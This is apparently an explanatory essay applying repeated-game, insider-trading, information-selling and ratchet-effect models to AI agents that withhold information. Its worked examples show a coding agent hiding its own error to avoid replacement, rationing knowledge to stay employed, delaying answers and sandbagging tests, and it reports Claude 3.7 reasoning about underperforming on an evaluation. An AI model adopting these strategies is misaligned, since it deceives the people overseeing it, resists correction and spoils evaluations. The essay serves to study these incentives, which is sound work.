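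- **Reveal nothing.** In the game with the coin toss, the graph of u is already a single hump, so the string lies along it and no leak raises the long-run average.
- **Reveal part.** In a third game, the opponent has three choices. It can hold the informed player to 0 if it knows the state, and also if it thinks both states equally likely, but not if it is 75% sure.

In the third game, the informed player picks T with probability 3/4 in state 1 and 1/4 in state 2, then repeats that choice in every round. The opponent becomes 75% sure of one state and never learns more. The informed player earns 1 per round this way, but would earn 0 by revealing the state or by revealing nothing. An agent can therefore gain most by giving a hint that is usually right but sometimes wrong.

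The theorem concerns long-run average payoffs. *The Maxmin Value of Repeated Games with Incomplete Information on One Side* (2025) extends half of it to other payoffs that depend only on the long run, and finds that the informed player can still guarantee the concave envelope. For some payoffs, however, the opponent cannot hold the informed player to the amount the informed player can guarantee, so the game has no single value. The theory also assumes that the players' interests are strictly opposed, but a coding agent and its supervisor both gain from working software, so the agent has reasons to speak that the thief lacks.

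### An insider with many chances to trade

The guard sees every move the thief makes, but an agent can use a secret for longer if other people's activity partly hides its own. *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (Kyle, 1985) models this with a trader who knows what a share will turn out to be worth. "Noise traders" buy and sell the same share at random. Market makers see only the total order, so they cannot tell how much of it comes from the insider, and they set the price at their best estimate of the share's value given the orders so far.

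Suppose outsiders expect the share to be worth $100, with a standard deviation of $10, and the noise traders' total order has a standard deviation of 1,000 shares. With only one round of trading, the insider in Kyle's equilibrium orders 100 shares for every dollar by which the true value exceeds $100. Each share ordered raises the price by half a cent. If the true value is $110, the insider buys 1,000 shares, which raises the price to $105 on average. The insider's expected profit is then $5,000, which is also the average profit over all possible values.

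Buying more would have moved the price further against the insider. The single order reveals half of the insider's information, in that it halves the market makers' uncertainty about the value, measured by variance. The insider cannot profit from the other half once trading ends.

With many rounds, the insider can split its trades into small orders and buy the first shares before the price has risen far. Kyle solves this version by backward induction, starting from the fact that the insider can make no new profit after the last round. In each earlier round, the insider compares how much an order would move the price now with how much it would move the price later. It has a reason to "save" its information if later orders will move the price less, and it should trade heavily now if they will move the price more.

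Kyle finds that as the time between rounds shrinks to zero, an order of a given size has the same effect on the price throughout the day. The insider's information then reaches the market at a constant rate. Half of it is still private halfway through the day, and none is by the close. Expected profit is exactly double the profit from a single round, or $10,000 in the example.

With a constant price effect, the insider would earn the same from any smooth schedule that uses up all its information by the close. But the steady schedule is the only one that both sides would stick to. If the market makers expected a different schedule, they would have to vary the price effect over the day to keep their estimates right, and the insider would then want to shift its trades.

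If noise trading doubles, the insider trades and earns twice as much, while prices come to reflect the insider's information at the same speed as before. Similarly, a coding agent's detour around the payments module would stand out less in a project where dozens of programmers change the code every day, so the agent could act on its knowledge more often before anyone noticed. The section on experiments reports what AI agents do in Kyle's market.

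### When nobody knows which round is last

Kyle's insider and the player who waits for round n both rely on knowing when the end will come. Suppose instead that after each round of Aumann and Maschler's game there is a probability δ of another round. Using the secret at once still earns 1/2. Ignoring it for as long as the game lasts earns

1/4 × (1 + δ + δ² + …) = 1 / (4(1 − δ)).

This exceeds 1/2 when δ is greater than 1/2, which means that the game lasts more than two rounds on average.

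The informed player can no longer save the secret for the last round, because it finds out which round was last only when the game is over. It could choose a date in advance, for example by ignoring the secret for k rounds and then using it if the game is still going. The expected payoff is then

(1 − δᵏ) × [payoff from never using it] + δᵏ × [payoff from using it at once].

This is an average of the two simple policies, so it can never beat the better one. If nothing has changed since yesterday, an agent that had good reason to wait then still has it today, so it may reach the end without ever using the secret.

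Partly using the secret can earn more than using it fully at once or never using it. At δ = 1/2, those two options each earn 0.5. Suppose instead that the informed player picks the right action with probability 3/4 in the first round and ignores the secret afterwards. It earns 3/8 in the first round. The opponent is then 75% sure of one state, so each later round is worth 3/4 × 1/4 = 3/16, and there is one later round on average. The total is 9/16, or about 0.56.

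A more devious plan earns 0.6. In the first round, the informed player picks the right action with probability 2/3. If that action pointed the opponent towards the wrong state, the player picks the right action in the second round. If it pointed towards the true state, the player tosses a coin to choose the second action. Whenever the first two actions differ, the opponent again thinks both states are equally likely, and the informed player restarts the plan. Some of the player's actions therefore obscure what earlier ones revealed.

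The same reasoning applies to any rule for random endings. An agent collects the reward at step t only if the task lasts at least t steps. Its expected total reward is therefore

P(T ≥ 1) × r₁ + P(T ≥ 2) × r₂ + P(T ≥ 3) × r₃ + …,

where T is the length of the task and rₜ is the expected reward at step t if the task gets that far. The weight on each step is the probability that the task lasts that long. Mandal, Radanović and colleagues (2023), in *Online Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Episode Lengths*, use this identity to turn learning with random episode lengths into learning with discounted rewards. If the chance of continuing is always δ, the weights are 1, δ, δ² and so on, which is ordinary discounting. If the task always lasts ten steps, the weight is 1 for the first ten and 0 afterwards.

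Real projects often fit neither pattern. Suppose the payments fault is worth 10 to the coding agent if it reports the fault immediately and 15 if it waits until final testing in week twelve. Nobody else will find the fault. At the end of week four, the company reviews its projects and cancels half of them. An agent that finds the fault in week two expects only 7.5 from waiting, so it reports the fault immediately. If it finds the fault in week five instead, it knows the project has survived the review, so it waits for the 15.

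An agent may also be unsure how risky its project is. Suppose half of all projects have a 95% chance of surviving each week and the other half have a 50% chance. A new project has a 72.5% chance of surviving its first week. If it survives three weeks, it is probably one of the safer ones, and its chance of surviving the fourth is about 89%. The agent becomes more willing to wait as the project goes on, even though the company has changed nothing. Mandal and colleagues cite Sozou, who showed that different beliefs about the risk of ending lead to different patterns of discounting.

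### An insider with a random deadline

In Kyle's model, everyone knows when trading will stop. *Insider Trading With a Random Deadline* (Caldentey and Stacchetti, 2010) replaces that known time with a public announcement that may come at any moment and makes the insider's information worthless. The 2007 version, *Insider Trading with Stochastic Valuation*, works out the case where the share's true value never changes. In that case, the information only the insider has shrinks by a constant percentage per unit of time, so some of it always remains until the announcement.

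Suppose trading lasts exactly ten weeks with a known deadline and ten weeks on average with a random one, and the insider does not otherwise discount later profits. With the known deadline, 50% of the information is still private after five weeks and none after ten. With the random deadline, 37% is still private after five weeks and 14% after ten. The random deadline makes the insider reveal more in the early weeks because the announcement could come at any time. It also removes the final rush, since the insider never knows that it must use its remaining information now. On average, a third of the information is still private when the random deadline arrives.

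The insider's expected profit is also lower. In the model, it equals the profit with a known ten-week deadline divided by √2, so an insider that would have earned $10,000 earns about $7,100, even though it has the same information and, on average, the same amount of time.

Caldentey and Stacchetti also study an insider who keeps receiving fresh news because the share's true value changes. If the announcement has not come by a certain date, the insider has by then revealed everything it knows, and from then on it reveals each piece of news almost as soon as it learns it. It still makes a profit because it trades on each piece of news just before the price reflects it. The prospect of that later profit gives it a reason to use up its old information quickly.

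How soon the insider's original secret becomes fully public depends on how much of the insider's advantage comes from that secret rather than from newer information. Suppose the announcement comes after one month on average, the insider does not discount, and the market's initial uncertainty equals four months' worth of news. The secret is then fully public after about 1.2 months. If news arrives more slowly, this takes longer, and with no news at all it never happens. By analogy, a coding agent that expects to find a new fault every week has less reason to save an old one than an agent that expects to find only one.

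### When the agent's own action ends the task

A coding agent can often end a task itself by submitting its answer. Mandal and colleagues give the example of a robot whose episode lasts until it completes its task, so the robot controls the episode's length.

Suppose an agent already has the answer and can take up to ten steps. It earns 1 point for each step it spends working and 5 points for giving the answer, which ends the task. It earns 5 points if it answers on the first step, but 9 + 5 = 14 if it works for nine steps and answers on the tenth.

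Backward induction leads to the same plan. On the tenth step, the agent can answer for 5 points or work for 1, so it answers. On the ninth, it can answer for 5, or work for 1 and then answer for 5, for a total of 6, so it works. It works on every earlier step for the same reason. The agent withholds the answer only because giving it would prevent the agent from earning more points. It doesn't need to hide the answer from a rival or wait for the answer to become more valuable.

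A risk of interruption makes delay less attractive. Suppose someone may stop the task after any step, and the agent then loses the 5 points for answering. Working one more step before answering is worth 1 + 5δ, where δ is the chance that the task continues. This is more than 5 only if δ is above 0.8, so the agent still delays with a 10% risk of interruption per step but answers at once with a 30% risk. Without the ten-step limit, if δ is above 0.8, the agent never answers, because it can always work another step first.

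Now suppose the agent loses 1 point for each working step instead of earning 1. Answering immediately still earns 5, while waiting until the tenth step earns −9 + 5 = −4, so the agent answers at once. In a related problem, called the stochastic shortest path problem, an agent tries to reach a goal while losing as few points as possible.

A penalty per step can also make the agent stop too early. Suppose three more steps of testing would reveal whether the answer contains a serious fault, and finding one would add 2 points to the agent's reward. If each step subtracts 1 point, the agent would end up 1 point worse off even if it found a fault, so it submits the answer unchecked. The supervisor gets a prompt answer but doesn't learn whether it has a serious fault, because the agent never looked for one.

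In these examples, the task ends after ten steps, and the agent can earn nothing after that. Training code may treat a time limit differently, as discussed in the section on reinforcement learning.

### When a disclosure gets the agent replaced

An agent can also end its work unintentionally by admitting a serious error, since the company may then replace it. The discount factor alone cannot represent this risk, because the chance of continuing depends on what the agent says. A company that tracked only its average replacement rate would miss the difference between agents that confess and agents that keep quiet.

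Suppose the coding agent earns 1 point for every week it stays on the project, and it has just discovered that it made an error. If it admits the error, it earns half a point for honesty, but there is a 40% chance that the company replaces it immediately. If it hides the error, there is a 5% chance each week that someone finds it before the agent collects that week's point. The company then replaces the agent, which loses that week's point and all later ones. On the last day, after collecting its final weekly point, the agent can confess and earn the half point without risk, because it has no future points to lose.

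With N weeks left, admitting the error now is worth 0.5 + 0.6N. Hiding it until the last day is worth

0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95ᴺ + 0.5 × 0.95ᴺ.

| Weeks left | Admit now | Hide until the last day | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 18.5 | 15.0 | Admit |
| 20 | 12.5 | 12.4 | Admit |
| 10 | 6.5 | 7.9 | Hide |
| 4 | 2.9 | 3.9 | Hide |

An agent that makes the error with at least 20 weeks left admits it at once, while an agent that makes it later hides it until the last day. With more time left, the agent loses more if it is replaced, but other people also have more time to find the error, and in this example the second effect is stronger. If nobody could find the error, the agent would always hide it until the last day. Confessions would then cluster at the end of the project, much as disclosures cluster near the end of the patent in Marinovic and Varas's model.

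When a project ends at random, the agent has no known last day on which it can safely confess. If the project has a 95% chance of continuing each week, the agent can expect 19 more weeks. Admitting the error is then worth 0.5 + 0.6 × 19 = 11.9, and hiding it for as long as the project lasts is worth about 9.3, so the agent admits it. If the agent knew the project would end in 19 weeks, it would narrowly prefer to hide the error and confess on the last day.

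The random end helps only if the project is likely to last. With an 80% chance of continuing each week, the agent can expect only four more weeks. Admitting the error is then worth 2.9 to the agent, while hiding it is worth about 3.2. The agent faces the same comparison every week, so it never confesses. If the last day were known, the supervisor would at least get a late report.

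## Releasing information in pieces to keep bargaining power

The thief and the insider trader profited by acting on their secrets themselves. A coding agent more often has to pass on what it knows, and may then have nothing left to bargain with. If a company keeps an agent on a project only because nobody else understands the payments code, the company loses that reason once the agent reports everything it knows. Anyone who sells information or teaches a trade has the same problem.

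### Why information is hard to sell

A buyer can't judge what a piece of information is worth without seeing it, but after seeing it no longer needs to pay for it. Economists call this Arrow's information paradox, after Kenneth Arrow. A patent solves the problem by letting the seller show an invention and still charge for its use, but a lot of useful information has no such protection.

Leppälä (2013) argues in *Arrow's Paradox and Markets for Nonproprietary Information* that buyers can often judge in advance whether information is relevant. A supervisor doesn't need to see a fix for failing payments to know that it would be valuable. The supervisor is then unsure whether the agent, as the seller, has the fix and whether it will hand it over once rewarded.

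### Selling in pieces

Suppose a secret is worth 100 to a buyer, and the seller cuts it into n equal pieces that cost nothing to hand over. The seller gives away the first piece, which shows the buyer that the secret is real. The buyer then pays for each further piece before receiving it. Each piece is worth 100/n, so the seller can charge up to that amount n − 1 times and collect at most

100(n − 1)/n.

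This is nothing for one piece, 75 for four pieces and 90 for ten. The buyer's only gain is the free piece.

Small pieces also limit what the buyer can lose. If the seller takes a payment and disappears, a buyer of ten pieces loses only that payment of 10. Until the last sale, the seller has a reason to deliver, because cheating would end the later sales. The last sale works in this example only because delivery costs nothing. If delivery had even a small cost, the seller would keep the final payment without delivering. A buyer who foresaw this would refuse to pay for the last piece. The seller would then have no reason to deliver the piece before it, and the same reasoning would apply to each earlier piece, so no trade would take place. A seller with a reputation to protect among other buyers could avoid this.

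The calculation also assumes that each piece is useful on its own. If the secret is the combination to a safe, the buyer can't tell from the first number whether the others are right, and so is again paying for something unseen. The buyer must also be unable to work out later pieces from earlier ones. If the free piece of a four-piece secret reveals the second piece too, the seller can collect only 50. Finally, the seller must have no rival, because two sellers with the same secret would undercut each other until the price was close to zero.

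A single fault in the payments code is hard to sell in pieces, because a programmer who knows which file it is in can probably find it. Ten unrelated faults would be much easier to sell one at a time.

### Proving competence a little at a time

In *Selling Information*, Hörner and Skrzypacz (2016) study a firm considering an agent for a project. If the agent is competent, she can prove it, but once she has, the firm has no reason to pay for the proof. They show when it is best for her to give away some of the evidence at the start and sell the rest "in dribs and drabs".

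A simplified example shows why this helps. The project earns the firm 1 if the agent is competent and loses it 1 if she isn't, and the firm initially thinks there is a 25% chance she is competent. A competent agent passes every test. Before taking each test, the agent collects a fee equal to what the test is worth to the firm.

A full test, which every incompetent agent fails, is worth 0.25 to the firm, because there is a 25% chance that the agent passes and the firm gains 1. But an incompetent agent collects the same fee before failing. Suppose the agent instead begins with a free, easier test that a competent agent always passes and an incompetent agent passes one time in three. If she passes, the firm thinks there is a 50% chance that she is competent, and it will pay 0.5 for the full test.

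The agent can also split the paid part. After the free test, she can sell another easy test for 1/3, and passing it raises the firm's confidence to 75%. She can then sell the full test for 1/4. A competent agent collects about 0.58 in total.

| Tests | Competent agent collects | Incompetent agent collects on average | Firm pays on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One full test | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
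| Free easy test, then full test | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Free easy test, paid easy test, then full test | 0.58 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Free easy test, then very many tiny paid tests | 0.69 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

The firm pays the same on average in every case, but more of the money goes to competent agents. *Information Selling under Prior Disagreement* (Rivera Mora and Rodriguez, 2025) points out that in Hörner and Skrzypacz's model, a seller who doesn't yet know her own type would be indifferent between selling gradually and selling all at once. Even with unlimited tests, the competent agent in the example collects only 0.69 of her project's value of 1. Hörner and Skrzypacz find that the agent can capture only part of the value of her information unless a third party takes part in the sale.

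Rivera Mora and Rodriguez show that a seller can raise her total expected revenue by splitting information if she and the buyer start with different beliefs. In their example, a manager must decide whether to update a firewall, and the right decision is worth 1. The manager is 90% sure of the answer, so a conclusive test is worth only 0.1 to him. The seller thinks both answers are equally likely. She first offers a free test that always raises doubts if the manager is wrong and does so one time in nine if he is right. A doubtful result lowers his confidence to 50%, so he will then pay 0.5 for the conclusive test. The seller puts the probability of a doubtful result at 5/9, so she expects to earn 5/18, or about 0.28.

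If the seller shared the manager's belief, she would expect a doubtful result only 20% of the time and would earn 0.1 either way. An agent may similarly gain by giving a free hint to a supervisor who is overconfident about the code. Rivera Mora and Rodriguez find that banning free samples may therefore be the best way for a regulator to protect buyers.

### Slowing an apprentice's training

A novice with no money can work in exchange for knowledge. *Relational Knowledge Transfers* (Garicano and Rayo, 2013) models an expert who could teach a novice everything at once. The novice starts with no cash, can leave at any time, and keeps whatever he has learned. If the expert taught him everything on the first day, he would have no reason to pay her afterwards.

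Suppose an expert is training a novice who would produce 100 a year once fully trained, and both value a payment next year at 92% of the same payment now. The expert could spread the training over two years. In the first year, she teaches the novice enough to produce 92, which he saves. With interest, his savings are worth 100 at the start of the second year. The remaining knowledge would let him produce 8 more every year, which is also worth 100 to him, so he pays her all his savings for it.

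The present value of this payment to the expert is 92. If she spreads the training over three years, she receives two payments with a total present value of 169. In general, training over T years is worth

(T − 1) × 0.92^(T−1) × 100

to her. A longer training period brings more payments but makes each one smaller. The best length is 13 years, which brings 12 payments with a total present value of about 441. Over those years, the slow teaching also destroys output with a present value of about 349.

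In the first year of this plan, the novice learns enough to produce about 37% of what a fully trained worker would. In the published version of the paper, Garicano and Rayo (2017) call this the "1/e rule", because the free share is close to 1/e (0.368) however patient the expert and the novice are. After that, the novice's output grows each year at the interest rate until he has learned everything.

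More patient people choose longer training, because a patient novice will keep working for knowledge he will receive much later. If a payment next year were worth only 85% of one now, training in the example would take seven years instead of 13. A novice can shorten training by paying cash, but only with a large amount. One who starts with 400 pays it all and still trains for 13 years, while one who starts with 1,250 can buy all the knowledge immediately.

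The expert's pace also depends on how the novice's skill will affect her. She teaches more slowly if he will become a competitor and faster if his knowledge makes her own work more productive. If that benefit is large and both are impatient, she may teach him everything at once. A coding agent that benefits when its colleagues understand the payments code has a similar reason to explain it early.

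Fudenberg and Rayo (2019), in *Training and Effort Dynamics in Apprenticeship*, add a choice of how hard the apprentice works and on which tasks. The master makes the apprentice work more than is efficient, with the most overwork and the most menial work at the beginning, because the apprentice is free to leave. Overwork in the fifth year would make leaving more attractive in all the earlier years, so the master would have to teach even more slowly to keep the apprentice. Overwork in the first year has no such effect. If the only excess work is menial, the apprenticeship lasts 1/r years, where r is the annual interest rate, or 20 years at 5%.

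Fudenberg and Rayo illustrate the model with sushi apprentices, who train for about ten years and spend 40 to 50 minutes massaging each batch of octopus. The examples are anecdotal, and long hours could have other causes, such as workers trying to impress their employers, but Fudenberg and Rayo argue that these causes don't explain why menial work declines over time. In their model, limiting only working hours can make training even slower, and limiting only the length of training can increase overwork.

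Slow teaching can also benefit the novice. In Fudenberg, Georgiadis and Rayo's *Working to Learn* (2021), every efficient contract has the novice learn as fast as possible at first, and then has the master hold back knowledge for a period. The knowledge still to come gives the novice a reason to stay, so the master can let him consume more than he produces early on.

### Keeping someone working

The person who wants the work done can also be the one who withholds information. In *Moving the Goalposts*, Ely and Szydlowski (2020) study a principal who knows how long a task will take and a worker who doesn't. The principal first makes the worker optimistic that the task is easy. If it is hard, she tells him only after he has done enough work that finishing is worthwhile for him.

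Suppose the task pays the worker 5, and each week of work costs him 1. An easy version takes two weeks and a hard one takes six. He would refuse the hard version if he knew in advance, because he would lose 1. But if he learns after two weeks that four more remain, he finishes, since the remaining work costs 4 and the reward is still 5. He will start without knowing the difficulty if the chance of an easy task is at least 25%.

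If only 10% of tasks are easy, the principal's silence isn't enough to make the worker start. She can raise his confidence by admitting at the outset that a task is hard in two-thirds of the hard cases. When she says nothing, the chance that the task is easy then rises to 25%, which is enough for him to start. This lets her withhold the truth in the remaining third of hard cases. The policy works even though the worker knows it and responds rationally, but the principal must be able to commit to it.

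Silence has less effect when the worker can see that the task is finished. In *Motivating Effort with Information about Future Rewards* (Liu, 2021), both the principal and the worker can see this, but only the principal knows how large the worker's reward will be. If the worker learns nothing about the reward from time spent without success, delaying the news helps the principal only if she is less patient than he is. Delaying guarantees his effort now but makes him more likely to stop later. A less patient principal cares more about the early gain, so she stays silent for as long as he will keep working and then tells him everything.

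The result changes if good tasks tend to finish sooner. A worker who hasn't succeeded then grows steadily more pessimistic. If the task is good, the principal can always gain by telling him so just before he would give up.

*Feedback Design in Dynamic Moral Hazard* finds that withholding feedback from a worker also makes him more expensive to motivate. The best arrangement in its model begins with a phase of non-stop work without feedback and ends with full transparency, so that the worker can stop as soon as he reaches the target.

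### Persuading someone to wait

Orlov, Skrzypacz and Zryumov (2020), in *Persuading the Principal to Wait*, apply similar reasoning to an irreversible decision, such as a regulator's recall of a drug. Public news about the drug arrives over time, and the manufacturer can run tests that reveal more. The manufacturer wants the regulator to wait longer than the regulator would like.

If the manufacturer can commit to future tests, its best policy is to promise full disclosure at a later date. The regulator then waits because the information will be worth having. If the manufacturer can't commit, the promise is credible only if their interests are close enough that the manufacturer will still want to reveal everything then. If their interests are further apart, the manufacturer "pipets" information, releasing just enough to prevent immediate action.

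For example, suppose a coding agent wants to keep a project going, but its supervisor thinks there is a 60% chance that the project is bad. Cancelling a bad project gains the company 1 and cancelling a good one loses it 1, so the supervisor is about to cancel. The agent runs a test that has a 20% chance of proving the project bad and otherwise lowers the supervisor's estimate to 50%. At 50% the supervisor is indifferent, and we assume the project continues. The test therefore raises the project's chance of continuing from zero to 80%. The supervisor expects a gain of 0.2 with or without the test, so on average the information doesn't help the company.

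In this model, the agent chooses which tests to run but can't hide the results, so it keeps the supervisor uninformed by avoiding tests that would reveal too much. Orlov and colleagues show that the same behavior can be an equilibrium when the agent already knows the answer. *Persuasion and Optimal Stopping* (2024) finds a broad class of problems in which the sender doesn't need to commit to a plan for releasing information, because the best plan remains best at every later stage and the sender has no reason to abandon it.

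If the agent instead wants the decision-maker to act sooner, then in Orlov and colleagues' equilibrium it reveals everything immediately, and it can end up worse off than if it had no information to offer. This is because a supervisor who is almost ready to approve a release may wait if the agent seems likely to offer more evidence soon. That gives the agent a reason to offer the evidence earlier, which makes waiting even more attractive.

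### When releasing everything at once is better

Every extra piece requires another exchange, and before it happens the buyer may leave, a rival may supply the rest, or the information may go out of date. Suppose the trade has a 10% chance of ending this way before each further sale. The seller of the secret worth 100 then expects to collect about 61 with four pieces, 62 with five and 55 with ten, so cutting the secret into more than five pieces lowers the expected total. If the buyer could make a binding offer of 65 for the whole secret today, the seller should accept it. If the chance of the trade ending were 50%, the seller should accept even an offer of 30.

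Impatience has the same effect on a seller, because later payments are worth less to her, but the opposite effect on Liu's principal, who benefits from silence at first and is harmed by it later.

Outside news can also be a reason to wait, as in Acharya's model. In *Dynamic Persuasion with Outside Information*, Bizzotto, Rüdiger and Vigier (2020) study someone who wants an offer accepted before a deadline while news arrives from other sources. Together, the deadline and the outside news give the persuader a reason to keep uncertainty high at first and persuade close to the deadline.

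An AI agent is in the seller's position if it gains from being kept running and the company keeps it for the information it has not yet revealed. Suppose the coding agent knows ten undocumented quirks of the payments system and earns 1 point for each week it stays. The company keeps it as long as its weekly handover notes contain something new. The agent earns 10 points if it writes down one quirk a week, but only 1 point if it writes down all ten in the first week.

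The company may be harder to exploit than an apprentice, because it can give the same files to a second copy of the model. If that copy finds eight of the ten quirks in the first week, the first agent has at most two left to ration. The first agent would have more left if its knowledge came from conversations or failed experiments that the files don't record.

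## Hiding ability so that later demands stay low

An agent can also hide its ability. If the coding agent finishes a week's work in two days, the company learns how much more it can ask for and may assign a longer list the next week. Economists call this the ratchet effect, because a good performance raises the standard for later ones. Bhaskar's *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined* traces the idea to discussions of Soviet planning, where a factory that met its target got a higher one in later years. Weitzman's *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (1980) describes using current performance to set future targets as an almost universal feature of economic planning. Managers therefore have to weigh a reward now against harder targets later.

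### A factory with spare capacity

Suppose a factory manager earns 5 for meeting a quarterly target of 6 units, and a bonus of another 5 for making 10. The factory is more productive than the planner realises, so making 6 units takes only 1 worth of effort from the manager, and making 10 takes 4. Once the factory has made 10 units, the planner raises the target to 10 and ends the bonus.

If there is only one quarter, the manager makes 10 units and gains 10 − 4 = 6, compared with 5 − 1 = 4 for making 6. With two quarters, it is better to hide the spare capacity first:

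| Plan | First quarter | Second quarter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make 10 units both times | 6 | 5 − 4 = 1 | 7 |
| Make 6 units, then 10 | 4 | 6 | 10 |

The manager loses 2 in the first quarter by hiding ability and gains 5 in the second. With a discount factor of δ, hiding is worthwhile when 5δ is more than 2, or when δ is above 0.4.

The threshold stays at 0.4 however many quarters remain, because delaying the first 10-unit quarter always loses 2 now and gains 5 one quarter later. A manager with a discount factor δ above 0.4 hides the capacity until the last quarter, or never shows it if there is no known last quarter. If δ reflects only the chance that the job continues, a 50% chance of another quarter is enough to make hiding worthwhile.

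### When the planner suspects hiding

The planner in this example assumes that a firm producing 6 units can produce no more. Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1983), in *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, study a planner who considers whether a firm with low output is hiding its ability. They compare what a productive firm loses now by hiding with the discounted gain it can expect later. That gain depends on what the planner believes after seeing low output.

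Suppose some factories in the example are unproductive and can make 6 units but not 10, and each unit is worth 2 to the planner. After a quarter in which a factory made 6 units, the planner can keep the old terms or demand 10 units for a payment of 5. Under the old terms, the planner gains 10 from a productive factory and 7 from an unproductive one. Under the tougher demand, the planner gains 15 from a productive factory but nothing from an unproductive one, which shuts down. The planner therefore does better with the tougher demand if the factory has more than a 58% chance of being productive.

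If half of all factories are productive, the productive ones can all hide safely, because the planner learns nothing from the first quarter and keeps the old terms. But suppose 80% are productive, and the managers don't discount future earnings. If all the productive factories hid, the planner would make the tougher demand anyway, and hiding would earn each manager 4 + 1 = 5 instead of 7. If none of them hid, the planner would take 6 units as proof of low productivity, and a manager who did hide would earn 10. In equilibrium, 35% of the productive factories hide, and the planner keeps the old terms for 40% of the factories that make 6 units.

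The planner can also make hiding more expensive by raising the first-period bonus. In an example by Freixas and colleagues, the cost of production rises with the square of output. If productive firms are twice as productive as the others and the discount factor is 0.9, their formula implies that all productive firms reveal themselves only if the bonus per unit is about 34% more than a unit is worth to the planner. If they are only 10% more productive, the bonus has to be more than three times that value. It can be cheaper to offer first-period terms that only productive firms will accept, even though the less productive firms then produce nothing.

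### Why small differences stay hidden

Laffont and Tirole (1988), in *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts*, consider a regulator and a firm whose efficiency could lie anywhere in a range. The regulator sees the firm's costs but not its effort, and can't commit to future terms. They prove that no first-period payment scheme will make firms at every efficiency level reveal how efficient they are.

A firm that reveals its exact efficiency earns no surplus in the second period, because the regulator then pays it just enough to keep it working. It can do better by imitating a slightly less efficient firm. For a small deception, the later gain is proportional to the size of the deception but the immediate loss is proportional to its square, so a small enough deception is always profitable. For example, if understating efficiency by 10% costs the firm 10 now and gains it 10 later, understating it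 by 5% costs about 2.5 and gains about 5.

The regulator could try to prevent this by paying more to firms that show greater efficiency. But any payment large enough to stop firms understating their efficiency also tempts slightly less efficient firms to overstate theirs. Those firms would work unusually hard for one period, collect the higher payment and quit.

When the range of possible efficiencies is narrow, the regulator's best scheme leaves many firms indistinguishable. Gerardi and Maestri, in *Dynamic Contracting with Limited Commitment and the Ratchet Effect*, study a firm and a worker who may deal with each other forever but can sign only short-term contracts. If both are very patient and the firm thinks the worker is unlikely to be highly productive, the firm offers a contract that doesn't separate productive workers from others.

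Laffont and Tirole also relay a colleague's report that garment workers at Levi's hid finished goods to avoid looking too productive. In experiments described in *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011) observed substantial ratchet effects without competition in the labor market, but competition nearly eliminated them, whether market conditions favored firms or workers. An employer that takes advantage of an able worker may lose that worker to a rival. An AI agent can't normally leave for another company, so such competition would not protect it.

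### Promising not to raise the target

If the planner could promise to keep the original terms, the factory manager would have no reason to hide the factory's ability. The manager would earn 6 + 6 = 12 by making 10 units in both quarters, compared with 10 by hiding first. The planner would also earn more from the productive factory over the two quarters, 20 instead of 17.

Laffont and Tirole reach the same conclusion in their model, where a regulator that can commit does best by offering the same terms in both periods and ignoring what it learned in the first. Freixas and colleagues point out that being able to commit never harms the planner, because the planner could always commit to whatever it would have done anyway.

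But once the factory has made 10 units, the planner can gain 15 in the second quarter by breaking the promise and only 10 by keeping it. A manager who foresees this will ignore the promise. Even an honest planner may leave, and the next one may not feel bound by the promise. The two papers also mention practical obstacles, such as the expense of writing contracts, the new information the planner may later receive, and the impossibility of describing in advance a task or technology that doesn't exist yet.

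An AI developer has similar difficulties. It could promise that a high test score won't lead to harder work, tighter restrictions or retraining, but its staff and policies will change, and it doesn't know what work it will want done in two years. The test might also reveal an unexpected dangerous ability, in which case keeping the promise could harm other people. The section on ways to make early disclosure the better choice discusses commitments further.

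### Test scores as evidence

A test of an AI system resembles the factory's first quarter if the developer uses the result to decide what the system may do later, or whether to retrain it. Sandbagging means deliberately performing below one's ability on a test. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen et al., 2025) reproduces an example from Anthropic's Claude 3.7. The model had read documentation saying that a high score in biology would prevent its deployment. In its written reasoning, it planned to give some wrong answers to stay below a 50% threshold. It then reconsidered, suspecting that the real test was whether it would do this, and submitted the correct answers.

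A correct answer to a hard question is strong evidence of ability, because a system that can't solve the problem could only get it right through a lucky guess or a leaked answer. A wrong answer is much weaker evidence of inability, since an able system can give one too. Kovařík and colleagues note that tests of a system that may be sandbagging can show that it has at least a certain ability, but not that it has no more.

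The unravelling described in the section on silence doesn't expose a sandbagging agent. Unravelling happens because agents with good scores show them to avoid being mistaken for worse agents, but a sandbagging agent wants to be mistaken for a less able one. The developer could treat every low score as a sign of hidden ability, but that would also cast suspicion on agents that really are less able and have no way to prove it.

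An AI system may hide an ability without planning to. Kovařík and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers evolved digital organisms and used test episodes to remove those that replicated quickly. The surviving organisms replicated slowly in the tests and quickly elsewhere. Selection favored organisms that behaved differently in the tests, so none of them needed to understand the tests.

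### Whether abler systems are better aligned

Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, ask how a developer should set permissions when a system can hide ability but can't fake it. They point to policies that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published in 2024 and 2025, which require stronger safeguards for models with more dangerous capabilities. If a lower score gives a system more freedom, a capable system has a reason to underperform.

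In one of their examples, the developer limits how large an action an AI agent may take, which we can think of as a spending limit. The right amount to spend on a job is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $1,000, and the agent knows the amount but the developer doesn't. The agent wants to spend more than the right amount, and the excess is its bias. The developer's loss is the square of the difference between what the agent spends and the right amount.

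Suppose the company knows the bias is $250. With a limit of L, the agent spends L whenever the right amount is above L − $250. These right amounts range from L − $250 to $1,000, and the company wants L to be the midpoint of that range, so the best limit is $750. In general, for a bias of up to $500, the best limit is $1,000 minus the bias.

Now suppose there are two equally likely kinds of agent. The less capable kind can handle spending of up to $800, and the more capable kind up to $1,000. The company can test for the higher capability and knows how large each kind's bias is.

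| | Less capable agent | More capable agent |
|---|---|---|
| **If more capable agents are better aligned** | | |
| Bias | $400 | $100 |
| Best limit | $600 | $900 |
| **If more capable agents are worse aligned** | | |
| Bias | $100 | $400 |
| Best limit | $800 | $600 |

If more capable agents are better aligned, the company can set a limit of $900 for agents that pass the test and $600 for those that fail. A capable agent would lose $300 of its limit by failing on purpose, so it passes. A less capable agent would also like the higher limit, but it can't pass. The company therefore does as well as if it had known each agent's ability and bias.

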